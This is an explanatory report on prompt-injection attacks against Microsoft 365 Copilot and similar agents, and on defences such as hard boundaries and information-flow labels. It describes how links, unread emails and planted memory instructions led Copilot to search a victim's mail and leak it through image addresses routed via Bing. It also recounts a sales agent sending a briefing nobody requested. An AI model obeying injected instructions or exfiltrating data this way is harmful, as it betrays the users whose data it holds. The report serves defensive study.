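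The security company Varonis found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which started with a link instead of a document. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a genuine Microsoft address that opens Copilot's enterprise search and fills in the query. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so the attacker could write a link that made it search the victim's mail and put what it found in the address of an image. Microsoft's filter neutralised images only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already requested the image. The browser would not load images from the attacker's site, but it accepted images from Bing, so the request went through Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address with the stolen text inside.

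With SearchLeak, one click could expose anything the victim had permission to open, including login codes in recent emails, salary files and acquisition plans. So oversharing inside a company also increases what an outsider can steal. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though its standard severity score is 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and that Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use.

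Both flaws are now closed, but the patches did not end this kind of attack. Varonis had already used the link technique against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise product. In August, Microsoft patched CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, which combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

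On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, each starting with an email the victim never opened. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's fixes to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its judgment that "too little progress has been made". Cato also sells security products, but the series of patches supports its judgment.

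Some of these reports use "zero-click" loosely. ReLeak did nothing until the victim asked Copilot for something, and Rehberger's attack needed a greeting. Both are still serious because they worked during normal use, but Sharbat's agent acted with no victim present.

Raz's prediction has held up. Microsoft has kept blocking particular wordings and ways to send data out, but researchers have kept finding others because the model still can't reliably distinguish retrieved text from instructions. Patching makes the attacks harder, though. When Rehberger retried an attack on consumer Copilot a few weeks before his talk, Copilot consistently blocked the document. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses to work together.

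There is no public evidence that criminals have used Copirate 365, SearchLeak or ReLeak against a company, but such a leak would be hard to notice. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still said that changes to Copilot's memory were not recorded in the audit log. Redmond doubted that, even with complete logs, an administrator would find the one record of customer data going to a stranger among all the records of Copilot's ordinary work.

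## What Raz advises companies to do, and how well the advice holds

On Friday 25 April 2025, half an hour before a call with a software vendor, Raz received an email from the "Copilot" of a sales tool that Zenity used but he didn't. He first suspected phishing, then saw that it was a briefing for the call. It summarised the "last meeting" and gave details of a deal, but there had been no last meeting and Raz wasn't working on any deal. The call was about a security flaw that Zenity had reported to the vendor, and what Bargury would say about it at RSAC, a large security conference.

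Raz told the story in his June post on Zenity Labs. He doesn't name the sales tool, and nothing in the post suggests that Microsoft made it. He doesn't name the vendor on the call either, but it may have been Microsoft, since the dates fit Sharbat's report on Copilot Studio. No attacker was involved. Raz wrote that "no harm was done", because as a vice president he was entitled to see the deal. But Friday is part of the weekend in Israel, and if he hadn't volunteered to work, a junior colleague who wasn't entitled to see it might have received the briefing.

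Raz asked about the tool's access, its logic and the impact of its mistake. He first asked how it had found his meeting. It may have read his calendar or his mail, perhaps under a permission that somebody had granted for the whole company. He then asked why it had matched the invitation to an unrelated deal, and could only guess that the guest list or the wording had caused the mismatch. Finally, he asked whether the same mistake could send a briefing to an address outside Zenity, and whether any log would show it.

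Raz wrote that proper controls at "at least 3 different choke points" could have reduced the risk or blocked it. He didn't list them, but his questions suggest what they might be. The company could have limited the tool to the calendars of people who used it. The tool could have asked the deal's owner to confirm the match. Before sending anything, it could also have compared the recipient with the list of people entitled to see the deal.

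### What disappears when nobody asks

In the hack.lu outline, Raz distinguished agents from copilots, which are supposed to be safe because they act only when a user asks. By that test, the sales tool was an agent, regardless of what its maker called it.

When a tool acts without a request, nobody who knows what the action is for sees the result before it goes any further. If a salesperson who knew the deal had asked for the briefing, they could have noticed that it covered the wrong one and discarded it. Their request would also have determined whose permissions the tool should use. Instead, the tool selected both the subject and the reader, and nobody saw the result until it was in Raz's inbox.

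That safeguard was never very strong, because a user who asks for one thing may not want everything the assistant then does. In the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the victim asked a harmless question and Copilot also followed instructions from an attacker's email.

### The advice, applied to a furniture shop

In the post, Raz recommends "two very old principles". One is to read the manual and go through all the settings. The other is threat analysis and risk assessment, which means working out how a system could cause harm, how likely that is and how much it would cost. Raz advises companies to redo this analysis when they add AI, or when a vendor adds it to a product they already use.

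The hack.lu outline adds three principles for building a copilot: separating the control plane from the data plane, "not putting too much power in the hands of AI", and isolating each user's context. The control plane determines what a system does, and the data plane carries the content. The outline lists the principles in one line, without examples.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that can be used to test Raz's advice. A furniture retailer's customer-service bot answers questions about products, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders.

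For this retailer, reading the settings means deciding whether customers must sign in and whose credentials the bot uses to look up orders. Someone has to be responsible for rereading them after an update, because defaults change. The advice is sound, but Raz's own story supports it only weakly. He thought it "entirely possible" that "some obscure setting" would have prevented the email, but he didn't identify one. He also had no reason to read the manual of a tool he didn't use, and reading it is the job of whoever installs the tool for the company.

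For the risk assessment, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests identifying the most serious action the agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. For the furniture bot, this might be a refund. If a customer can have a refund sent to a new bank account, the retailer should pay refunds only to the original card or have an employee approve large ones. The guide also recommends recording what will trigger a new review. Connecting the bot to incoming email should be one of those triggers.

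The retailer can start separating instructions from data by leaving product reviews out of the bot's knowledge, because strangers write them and could plant instructions in them. The assembly guides and returns policy are written by the retailer's own staff, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk of a planted instruction low if the bot reads only internal material. The retailer can also have the bot send every email to the address in the customer's record, never to one taken from the conversation.

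Limiting the AI's power means letting the bot read prices but not change them. The retailer can isolate each user's context by taking the customer number from the login, so a request for somebody else's order returns nothing. These two measures would have prevented the free trip and the leaked card numbers in Tenable's test of a travel bot.

### What depends on Microsoft

The retailer can make most of these decisions alone. It can't change how Copilot Studio assembles the text the model reads, or whether a sentence in a retrieved document can lead the model to use another tool. Microsoft also controls the injection filter and the defaults, and can change them for every customer at once.

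OpenAI's guide divides responsibility in much the same way. The company that runs the platform secures the service and any credentials it stores, while the customer decides who may use an agent, which data it can reach and when a person must approve an action. This split suits OpenAI, which runs such a platform, but it also matches what each side can change. Budget matters too, because some of the new Microsoft features for containing agents that Abdo (2026) announced in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* are in the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription.

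### Whether a model can tell instructions from data

Current models can't do this reliably, though they have become much better at it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reprints July 2026 results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 3.1%. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had done better on the benchmark than any of the company's earlier models.

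So the choice of model can change the risk tenfold. But a bot that answers email gives an attacker far more than 15 attempts. If every batch of 15 had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent a thousand emails would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. That probably overstates the danger, because failed attacks tend to resemble each other and somebody might notice a thousand strange emails. Still, 2% is too high if the bot can send out the whole customer database. The risk also depends on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack was typed into the chat, but failed more often when it arrived through tools and outside content.

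Bruce Schneier, the security writer who runs the blog, commented that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case". A reader objected that the paper he linked to was about users talking a model out of its own rules, not prompt injection. The reader accepted that models which take in everything as one stream of text may always confuse instructions with data, but thought other designs could avoid this. The reader's narrower claim is easier to defend than Schneier's, and it is enough for a company choosing a bot today. Raz's principle is only useful if software around the model enforces the separation.

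### Bargury's soft and hard boundaries

Bargury argued for this in July 2025, in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*. He calls a limit "soft" if it depends on a model behaving as its developers trained or told it to, including filters that use AI to spot injected instructions. A hard boundary is ordinary software that makes an action impossible. It fails when the software has a bug, which somebody can fix. Some wording will always get past a soft limit, and Bargury argues that this isn't a bug, because the model is working as designed.

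His main example is Microsoft 365 Copilot. After a long effort, his team found that text Copilot had retrieved could make it start a new action, such as a web search. Microsoft could have used a separate retrieval agent that couldn't search the web, and then the wording of the retrieved text would not have mattered. According to Bargury, only strict control of data flow had ever stopped his team from achieving a zero-click attack.

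He acknowledged that hard boundaries can be bypassed. Salesforce's assistant Einstein displayed customer records in a fixed panel without passing them to the model, so an instruction hidden in a record had no effect, "until someone finds a bypass". Two weeks later, according to the Zenity Labs archive, Sharbat published a zero-click attack that corrupted data in Einstein. Bargury gave Copilot's refusal to display images as another example of a hard boundary. The flaws of 2026 support his distinction there, because Rehberger and Varonis both got around the refusal through gaps that Microsoft could close in its software.

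Zenity sells controls of this kind, so agreement from outside the company is useful. Brauchler (2025) said in the Black Hat talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that AI filters are statistical measures and should only back up firmer controls. OpenAI's guide likewise calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

Bargury offers less guidance on what to do next. He conceded that hard boundaries make agents less useful, and that vendors competing for customers were removing them one by one. His post then stops mid-sentence, just as it announces the solution, presumably as a joke. Nine days later, in the abstract for WHY2025, Raz promised to say which vendors' measures had prevented the worst zero-click attacks, but the abstract doesn't name any.

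### Designs that restrict an agent after it reads

Researchers have worked out hard boundaries in more detail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they propose limiting what agents can do.

Their strictest design for the furniture bot has a fixed list of requests. The software matches the customer's message to the nearest request on the list and carries out that request. If a model then has to write up the result, the software first removes the customer's original message, so nothing in it can influence the reply. A maker could probably get close to this in Copilot Studio with scripted topics. But a bot built this way turns away any reasonable request its developers didn't think of.

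Email is harder to secure. If an assistant fixes its plan before it opens a message, for instance to look up an order and reply to the sender, an injected instruction can't add a step, but it can still change what goes into the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker's email that makes the assistant look for other confidential information and hide it in the answer as invisible characters. A bot like Sharbat's replica of the McKinsey agent would therefore need more than a fixed plan.

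In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, use labels that the software attaches to data and the model can't remove. One label lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David another, then only Ben and Carla may receive text based on both. The agent needs a person's approval to send data to anyone not on that list, unless it decided to send the data before reading anything untrusted. This would have stopped the replica from emailing customer records to Sharbat, however he worded his instructions.

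Earlier systems of this type completed up to 30% fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because in real use a person would have to approve each risky step the unprotected agents took. With OpenAI's older o3-mini model, their design, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks without needing any approval. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% without approval. In a second test, on copies of two websites, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. That test was easy for Prudentia, though, because it only had to comment on a post or upvote it, and it could do both without reading the untrusted text.

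Kolluri and colleagues point out that labels don't prevent ordinary mistakes by the model. Raz's sales tool made such a mistake when it matched a call to the wrong deal. With labels, the tool would still have made the wrong match and sent Raz the briefing, because he was allowed to read it, but the software would have blocked the same email to a junior colleague who wasn't. This protection depends on accurate lists of readers, so if a company lets all its staff open the salary file, this rule won't keep the file's contents from anyone inside the company.

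Labels also tend to spread. When an agent reads one confidential record, everything it writes afterwards counts as confidential, and the software starts to block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in teams of agents, without using real models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced this blocking. Spreading the work over more agents also reduced it, but created many more connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated the problem, and they concluded that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

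For the furniture retailer, this would mean one bot for customers' orders and another for general questions. The first bot would still need an exception to give a customer's address to the delivery firm. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, warns that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. Here, they would need to check that the delivery firm gets addresses only for the orders it is carrying.
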